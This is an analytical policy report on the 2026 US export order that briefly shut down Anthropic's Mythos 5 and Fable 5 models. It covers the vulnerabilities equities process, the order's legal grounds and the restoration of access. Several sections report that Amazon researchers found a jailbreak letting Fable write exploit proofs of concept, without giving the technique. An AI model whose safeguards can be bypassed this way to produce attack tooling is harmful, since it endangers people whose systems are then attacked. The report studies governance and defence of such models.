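1. The agency that found it notifies the secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest at stake have five business days to agree or object. Those that disagree then have seven business days to reach a consensus.
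4. The board, which meets monthly or sooner if the matter is urgent, approves the consensus or votes.
5. An agency that disputes the vote has five business days to appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year.

The vendor could therefore wait about two months to learn of a disputed flaw, even without an appeal. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling certain users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

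AI models have changed the answers to some of the questions the board has to ask. The board asks how likely an adversary is to find the flaw on its own. As models like Mythos spread, a secret flaw should stay secret for less time, which strengthens the case for reporting it. The board also asks whether the agency has other ways to get the same intelligence. A model that finds flaws easily can supply replacements, so the agency loses less by giving one up. But the board must also consider whether enough users will install the fix, since adversaries can study a patch to learn what it repairs and then attack everyone who has not installed it. Microsoft's monthly update for September fixed a record of about 972 flaws (Schneier, 2026), and system owners may struggle to keep up at that rate.

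The board also handled far fewer flaws before Mythos. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had withheld in earlier years and reconsidered. The intelligence agencies do not track how many of these the vendors patched. Anthropic had 1,500 confirmed bugs from Mythos and expected as many as 3,900, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. Most of those would never come before the board, because its rules exempt flaws that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. But the comparison suggests that the NSA could easily overwhelm the board's monthly meeting if it ran Mythos on foreign and commercial software at a similar scale.

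Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes loopholes that let the government keep some flaws out of review. The 2017 rules exclude categories of flaws covered by sensitive operations or agreements with partners, and the details are classified. A non-disclosure agreement with a private company can also limit what the government may reveal. The terms between the NSA and Anthropic are not public, so it is unclear whether any such limit applies to flaws found with Mythos.

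### Whether early access reduces the danger

Early access gives the NSA a head start in closing holes in classified networks. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argued that organisations need to strengthen their defences within months, with the government helping to decide which flaws to patch first. Access also gives officials their own evidence of what a model can do. Without it, they would have to rely largely on the developer's account. Schneier and Lie (2026) objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* to leaving such a technology to the judgement of the company that made it.

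An agency that breaks into networks has a reason to welcome models that write better exploits, to resist limits on its own use of them, and to delay reporting what it finds. The NSA's director also decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models, so the official who assesses the danger leads an agency that benefits from it. The NSA had Mythos while CISA, which only defends networks, still did not, and reports of offensive use followed within about two months. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, although that dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

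There is no public evidence that the NSA has asked a developer to make a model more dangerous. Buchanan pointed out that Mythos is a general-purpose model, so its hacking ability did not depend on demand from a spy agency. Commercial developers would probably build such models anyway. The NSA's incentives are more likely to affect what happens to the security flaws it finds.

Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to report each year how many flaws agencies submitted to the equities process and how many they disclosed to vendors. That report is classified, and its public appendix gives only the number disclosed. If the 2026 figure is close to 39, the public will not be able to tell whether the NSA found few flaws with Mythos or kept most of them secret.

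## The June 2026 export order and how it was decided

While the NSA was using Mythos, it was also pressing the administration to restrict who else could use it. *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction of events for Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), cites a Washington Post report that the agency was urging emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5. Security officials had lost trust in Anthropic over its growing list of Mythos users. The company had given the government the names of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved them. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

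Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that White House officials said they first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a case like this, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to the company said Anthropic had revoked a telecom firm's access without any such threat. Even if nobody made the threat, export controls were under discussion before anyone had reported a problem with Fable, according to the Post's account.

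### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable on Tuesday, June 9, after notifying the government of the date several times. Officials did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Neither approval nor silence had legal force, because Executive Order 14409 had made cooperation voluntary. But if either account is right, officials had a chance to raise concerns before the release.

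Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak that they thought gave access to information useful in a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

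The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official said colleagues spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Amodei and other Anthropic officials argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the demand.

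Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei, on President Trump's instructions, to tell him a letter was coming, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline and called back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

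The letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. If the US official's account of the second call is accurate, Lutnick knew the order would cut off everyone and intended that. Another administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems. That is a reason to keep a hacking tool from everyone, including Americans. Export law covers only foreign access, so Commerce used a restriction on foreigners to get a recall that it probably could not have ordered directly.

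Over the weekend, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke several times with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. Cairncross also joined a meeting with the company's technical staff at Commerce on Monday, June 15.

### Three accounts of the decision

Most of the administration's account came from anonymous officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a public version, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares with Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, spoke on the record at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and did not mention Anthropic. Members asked him about the order, and S&P Global (2026) reported his answers. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs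 a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) also covered the hearing.

| | Administration officials and Sacks | Anthropic | Kessler |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the order | Amazon's warning, after an earlier dispute over a foreign firm's access to Mythos | The government's belief that someone had found a jailbreak | An evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not "a phone call" |
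| How serious the problem was | The jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find | It raised national security concerns |
| What happened before the letter | Officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and Anthropic refused | Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and no details, and the company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Other departments did not review the order, and the rules did not require them to |
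| What the order was for | Keeping the models locked until government systems were stronger | The company called the order a misunderstanding | Limiting the models' spread, and moving towards common standards for reviewing frontier models |

Kessler's remark about the phone call does not rule out that Jassy's warning started the process. Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, so officials had about a day to evaluate what Amazon had found. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the testing unit.

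The government's best evidence came after the order, when CAISI and the NSA examined Anthropic's first fixes and, according to the US official, judged them inadequate. This suggests that the specialists saw a real weakness. Outside experts mostly sided with the company. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions and arguing that other leading models had the same problem. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

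Both groups could be right if Fable had a real weakness that its competitors shared. That would justify asking for a fix, but it would not explain why Commerce restricted only one developer. One official answered that no other model had reached Mythos's level. This is a fair point about Mythos, since Anthropic had withheld it from the public for the same reason. It is weaker for Fable, because the dispute was about how much of Mythos's ability the jailbreak released.

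Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business that one senior official cited the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Some observers suspected the order was revenge for the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. The White House said the two disputes were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic.

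### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". These are technologies essential to national security that existing controls do not already cover. The text, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lays down a sequence:

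1. The president leads a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify these technologies. They must consider how far other countries have developed them, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would stop them spreading. The public must have a chance to comment.
2. Commerce sets controls on the technologies that this process has identified. It can publish a regulation, or it can impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence.
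3. In deciding how strict to be, Commerce must take into account which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. It has to require licences for countries under an American embargo, but it can leave a company's ordinary sales of a finished product uncontrolled.

Lutnick used the interim control in step 2. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The control allows quick action, but only on a technology that the agencies have already identified in step 1. Commerce would therefore need an identification broad enough to include commercial AI models. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review, so officials probably did not make a new identification for Mythos and Fable.

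The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. The general rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is meant for the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The listed services include Russia's GRU.

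Paragraph (b) covers cases where the exporter knows of no such customer. BIS can notify a single company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach one of these services, or support the weapons and military equipment they use. BIS reviews any application with a presumption of denial. As written, the June letter would apply that presumption to a request on behalf of a Canadian bank as well as one from a Chinese firm.

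The case for using this rule on Anthropic probably rested on the risk that military hackers would use Fable to find and exploit software flaws. If a jailbreak released those abilities, the hackers could get them through an ordinary account. Chinese users were already reaching Claude through proxies that hid their location, so a ban on accounts in China and Russia alone would have missed many of them. Mayer Brown's analysis accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for the concern.

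Each provision covers a gap in the other. Section 4817 is not limited to a list of hostile countries, but it depends on the agencies' earlier work. Section 744.22(b) does not require that work, but Commerce must connect the exports to particular military services. Neither clearly supports a worldwide ban on its own, and a court might have asked whether citing both was enough.

### Whether using a model is an export

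Both provisions apply only to exports. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that a customer can use a program running on someone else's computers without receiving an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so their use of Fable looks much like the cases in the opinions.

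The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on June 30. The bill suggests that the House thought BIS lacked the power that Lutnick used five months later. This isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence.

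Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered three things that Commerce might be controlling. The model's weights fit the law best, but a control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The model's answers might also qualify. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could be technology even when a chatbot writes them. That argument covers only dangerous answers, so to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which the two sides disputed. The third possibility was to treat any access to the running model as an export, which Rozenshtein thought far from clearly lawful.

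Lutnick did not say in the letter which controlled items the models were needed to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown noted in its analysis that the regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models". But the word has been there since at least 1996, long before systems like Mythos existed.

The order's reach was also new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that Commerce fairly regularly sends is-informed letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. The June letter instead required a licence for access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located", in Lutnick's words as quoted by Business Standard. It applied equally to a British government tester, a French engineer living in San Francisco and a GRU officer. The risk of access through proxies makes some control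 on third countries sensible, but it doesn't explain why Commerce included Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company had already hired and could supervise.

Lawyers disagreed about how much these problems weakened the order. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and sounder than the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic, but he shared the doubt about remote use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also described the order as stretching laws on technology transfer to cover mere use.

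### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, brought these arguments to court before Anthropic did. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. It had been using Fable 5 to build its product and lost access when Anthropic shut the model down. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also planned to ask for a preliminary injunction.

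Legion LegalTech claimed that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the main emergency-powers statute allow, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. It also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* that he feared the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

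Legion dropped its claims in early July, days after Commerce lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export, so Commerce could make that claim again. Anthropic was never a party, and it publicly thanked the administration during the suit for working to resolve the matter.

### The ordinary process and the shortcut

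A licence application comes at a later stage than an is-informed letter, but the comparison shows how much Commerce normally has to consult before making a much smaller decision, such as whether one company may send one product to one customer.

BIS has nine days to do its first checks on an ordinary application, and then decides the case or refers it to other departments. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the State Department can review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must explain why and cite the law it relies on. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

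The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* also sets out what happens when the departments disagree. The case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes, and then to a review board chaired by the Commerce Secretary. After that, the head of a department can appeal to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain pauses, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions. An applicant facing denial is told the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific reasons, and has 20 days to respond.

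| | Ordinary application | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a company may make a particular export | Whether Anthropic needed a licence for any foreign access at all |
| Other departments | Defense, Energy and State can review and appeal | No formal sign-off |
| Reasons | Objecting departments must give them, and the applicant receives them | Legal provisions and a general risk, without the facts behind them |
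| Time | Up to 90 days, plus pauses | Immediate effect |

Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that BIS does not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for an is-informed letter. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules on frontier models.

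Speed is the main argument for the shortcut. If a jailbreak had given hundreds of millions of people a strong hacking tool, a 90-day review would have been too slow to help. Congress anticipated this when it allowed interim controls. But Commerce could have sent the letter on Friday and asked the other departments for their views over the weekend, or limited the order to new foreign accounts while it investigated. The government brought in CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices for technical talks only after the models were offline.

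In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked twelve questions that they thought Commerce should have settled before issuing the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-comment process in section 4817, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and who had carried out the technical tests. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the government had tested them all against one standard. Several questions were about lifting the order, including what Anthropic had to do and who would decide.

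The comparison with other models matters most, because section 4817 requires the agencies to consider development of the technology in other countries and whether controls would work. CAISI had measured Chinese models' hacking abilities weeks earlier, so the government had some of the evidence it needed.

The law also requires the agencies to consider the effect on American development. Rozenshtein pointed out that by barring foreign employees, the letter could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. A short consultation might have avoided this problem. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 rule on June 26, two weeks after imposing it.

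The government's own use of the models might also have come up in a review, since the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which can comment on licence applications. Hegseth's hostility to Anthropic makes it hard to know whether the Pentagon would have supported Mythos. The Energy and State departments, which deal with national laboratories and allied governments, had fewer reasons not to comment.

Commerce and Anthropic negotiated the settlement over eighteen days "outside of public view", according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The letter called the export power an "infrequently used authority".

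### Whose decision it was

Lutnick signed the order under his department's legal authority, but the evidence suggests that Commerce did not start the process and did not make the decision alone. Amazon's warning went to the White House and the Treasury. Bessent was the contact for the warning, although he does not directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls weeks earlier over the foreign telecom firm, and that concern about Chinese access was still part of the case in June. A US official said Trump told Lutnick to call Amodei.

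Most of this account comes from anonymous sources, who had their own reasons for describing the decision as they did. Kessler, speaking on the record, said the order resulted from the government's own assessment of the risk. His account is compatible with theirs because he was explaining the grounds for the order, not who had asked for it. He also said that judging the models was CAISI's work, which leaves BIS with a small part in it. BIS was asking Congress for 38 more posts in its licensing unit, including engineers and technical experts.

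Commerce had more influence over the form of the order. Lutnick's letter applied it worldwide and to both models, and his department led the technical talks that followed. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Trump's executive order. The NSA had also wanted emergency controls, but Commerce's were broad enough to cut off some NSA staff.

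## What the order cost the security agencies and how it was lifted

The June 12 order applied only to foreigners, and the NSA hires only US citizens, so in theory its staff could have kept using Mythos 5, but Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts received notice that their access was ending. A US official told the Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams had also lost Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

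The NSA may have kept some access to Anthropic's models. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that day that its other models would stay available. This fits the account of the person who told Defense One that the NSA could perhaps still use earlier versions under prior arrangements. It is harder to reconcile with the official's remark about the red teams, because Glasswing had begun with an earlier version, Mythos Preview. One possible explanation is that the NSA had more than one agreement with Anthropic.

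The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that White House and intelligence officials had been pushing forward another agreement, a classified contract that would let the NSA use Anthropic's technology for a variety of purposes. So the administration was arranging a long-term supply of Anthropic's models for its largest spy agency in the same weeks that it was threatening the company with export controls.

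How much NSA work stopped in June is not public. The clearest statements about how useful Mythos was come from a separate dispute over the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems, and a recently departed senior official said that giving it up would be "unilateral disarmament", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). These officials were resisting a permanent ban and had reason to stress the loss. Eighteen days without the newest version would have done much less harm, especially if analysts still had an older one.

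### Allies and private defenders

Commerce made no exception for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the other four governments lost whatever access they had to the two models. While the order was in force, the alliance warned that frontier AI could sharply change the threat from hacking within months.

Britain's loss is the best documented. In April, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute. The institute had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the order shut out one of the few government bodies that could have given Washington an independent opinion on the jailbreak. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. TNW reported in *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the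 Anthropic AI ban* that a source close to Trump had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies were testing and hospitals were piloting.

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

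Private defenders made up the largest group of Mythos users. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access through Glasswing in early June. These firms could still use weaker Anthropic models or a competitor's.

| Who | What they lost on June 12 | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos 5, in at least parts of the agency | No later than the end of the controls, as far as is known |
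| British government testers | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Fable 5 on July 1; the date for Mythos 5 is not public |
| European Union | The access to Mythos it had just been offered | Its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September |
| American companies in Glasswing | Mythos 5 | June 26 for a chosen group, later for the rest |
| The general public | Fable 5 | July 1 |

### The open letter and the case for hardening first

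Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the cybersecurity executives' June 14 open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. Two days later it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's AI officer, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier both signed it.

The signatories agreed with the government that AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software and write exploits for them. They argued that defenders therefore need the best models to find the flaws first. They added that Chinese models were only months behind, and that anyone could reproduce the worrying behaviour on GPT-5.5, on Anthropic's older models or on the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) quotes them as saying that the order had taken the best tools from defenders "without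 any real risk to justify it". They asked Commerce to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process for judging such risks.

There is some tension in this argument, because if other models are nearly as good as Fable, attackers gain little from it but defenders also lose little when it disappears. The signatories can answer that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do work that many models can do, whereas defenders in Glasswing lost Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and much stronger hacking skills. That answer works for Mythos, but defenders probably lost little with Fable, since its classifiers pass most security requests to a weaker model anyway.

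People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use them to understand what to fix, and attackers can build on them. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, argued that any fix for the jailbreak would also make the model less useful to defenders. Others feared that developers would remove such skills from their models to avoid punishment. Stamos said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". That overstated what Commerce had done, because the order left every other American model on the market. But developers could not know which skill would prompt another order.

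Officials had argued the opposite two days before the letter appeared. One said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened".

The defenders needed the model to harden government systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* warned that the restrictions could waste a brief opportunity to do so. The shutdown included the NSA's red teams, which slowed the hardening that was supposed to end the shutdown. When Lutnick later lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's cooperation and a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. He did not announce that government systems were now secure.

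### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Access came back in two stages. On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that safeguards were good enough to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to organisations on a list attached to the letter, or to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta, roughly half as many as had Mythos before the order. Chatham House noted that all were American.

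Commerce kept its restrictions on Fable 5, the model involved in the jailbreak, so Mythos 5 returned first even though it has fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the main worry was who would use the models. Anthropic knows every organisation that has Mythos 5, and limiting access to a few vetted users lowers the risk even when the model refuses very little. Anyone with an account can use Fable, so its safety depends much more on its classifiers.

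The list also made access depend on whether Commerce trusted a person's employer, not on the person's nationality. A Canadian engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but the Canadian government could not. Commerce could have written the June 12 letter this way, so that the defenders it trusted did not lose the model for two weeks. Lutnick's list is not public, so it is unclear whether the NSA was on it or needed to be.

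On June 30, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote on X that he did so after BIS evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, "diversion" means goods reaching someone who should not have them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

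The withdrawal did not immediately restore allies' access. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding their access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that on July 1 a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic and said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

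Britain's institute had a further setback in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it the model to test. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model and reported that comparable American organisations did get it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether the June order played a part. At about the same time, OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release, which is evidence against a general American withdrawal from British testing.

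### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic set out its side of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Users pay for this, because the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. The company also made four broader commitments to the government:

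- **Early access.** Government partners will be able to test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Warnings.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
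- **Resources.** The company will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation standards.

Anthropic wrote that these commitments combined existing work with new proposals but did not say which was which, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the order. The company had already been sharing models with CAISI, which suggests that the early testing was partly an extension of that work.

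Lutnick made Anthropic's promises a condition of keeping its products on the market, though the company had presented them as voluntary collaboration. His June 30 letter, which Reuters saw, said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. He added that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments, according to DW.

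The two sides also described the safeguards differently. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official had told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the company's first fixes inadequate. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but the particular gap stayed open until the final classifier closed it. CAISI could settle this, but the White House had reportedly told it that month to stop publishing its findings.

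Neither side has published Amazon's report or the list of trusted partners. The text of the "protocols" that Lutnick mentioned is not public, and he did not say what would count as a breach. Anthropic did not name the government partners that will get early access, or say who decides whether a new model is advanced enough to require it. Fox Business noted that day that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick's reference to the risks "now presented" implies that something had reduced them since June 12. The new classifier is the most likely reason for Fable, but it cannot be the reason for Mythos 5, which Commerce had released to trusted partners four days earlier.

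### A worked example

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the order did more good than harm. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how they combine.

Suppose that without an order, an adversary has a 10% chance each month of getting hold of the model's abilities, and that the resulting attacks would do 100 units of harm. Suppose also that only 20% of that harm requires this model, because the adversary could do the rest with another one. The order then prevents an average of 0.10 × 100 × 0.20 = 2 units of harm a month. If defenders who lose the model leave flaws open that lead to 3 units of harm a month, the order does 1 unit of net harm.

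If 80% of the harm depends on this model, the order prevents 8 units of harm a month while defenders lose 3, so the order is worthwhile. The break-even point is 30%, because 0.10 × 100 × 0.30 = 3.

Commerce could also exempt trusted defenders from the start, as it did in part on June 26. Suppose this cuts the defenders' loss to 1 unit but leaves a 1% monthly chance that the model leaks through one of them. The order then removes 9 of the 10 percentage points of risk.

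| Invented case | Harm prevented per month | Defenders' loss per month | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the harm depends on this model | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 80% of the harm depends on this model | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| 20% depends on it, trusted defenders exempt | 1.8 | 1 | +0.8 |

With the exemption, the order is worth having even under the least favourable assumption, because the exemption removes two-thirds of the order's burden while giving up a tenth of its benefit. An exemption would not always be enough to justify an order.

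Commerce would probably dispute the 10% monthly chance. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the risk of the model spreading, and officials had already objected to a foreign telecommunications firm on Anthropic's list. If the chance were above 15% a month, the order would do more good than harm even with the 20% share. Officials would also argue for a share above 20%, since one of them said no other model had reached Mythos's level.

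CAISI is best placed to estimate that share because it compares American models with Chinese ones. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration that Fable had produced for Amazon. This suggests a very low share for the jailbreak, although Anthropic chose the comparison and it covers only one exploit. For Mythos 5 the share was probably much higher, but its users were few and vetted, so the chance of diversion should have been lower. The order covered both models even though they probably differed in how exposed they were and how hard they were to replace.

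The NSA would dispute the 3 units, since its officials thought losing Mythos would seriously weaken their own work. It had also pressed for emergency controls on foreign access, so it would probably agree with Commerce that the 10% was too low. These positions are consistent if the agency wanted to keep using the model while others could not, which is the third case in the table. The Pentagon's leaders might put the loss close to zero, because Pentagon officials say they have replaced Anthropic's Claude with other companies' models on nearly all the military systems that used it. But they replaced Claude for Government, not Mythos, so this is weak evidence about the NSA's loss.

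The sum counts only the months when the order is in force, so it leaves out several longer-term harms. Foreign governments will remember that Washington can cut them off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the episode would strengthen the push for home-grown models and for open ones, many of them Chinese. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, saw a conflict with Washington's aim of getting allies to build on American technology. If developers respond by weakening the security skills of future models, defenders will still be worse off after Commerce lifts the order.

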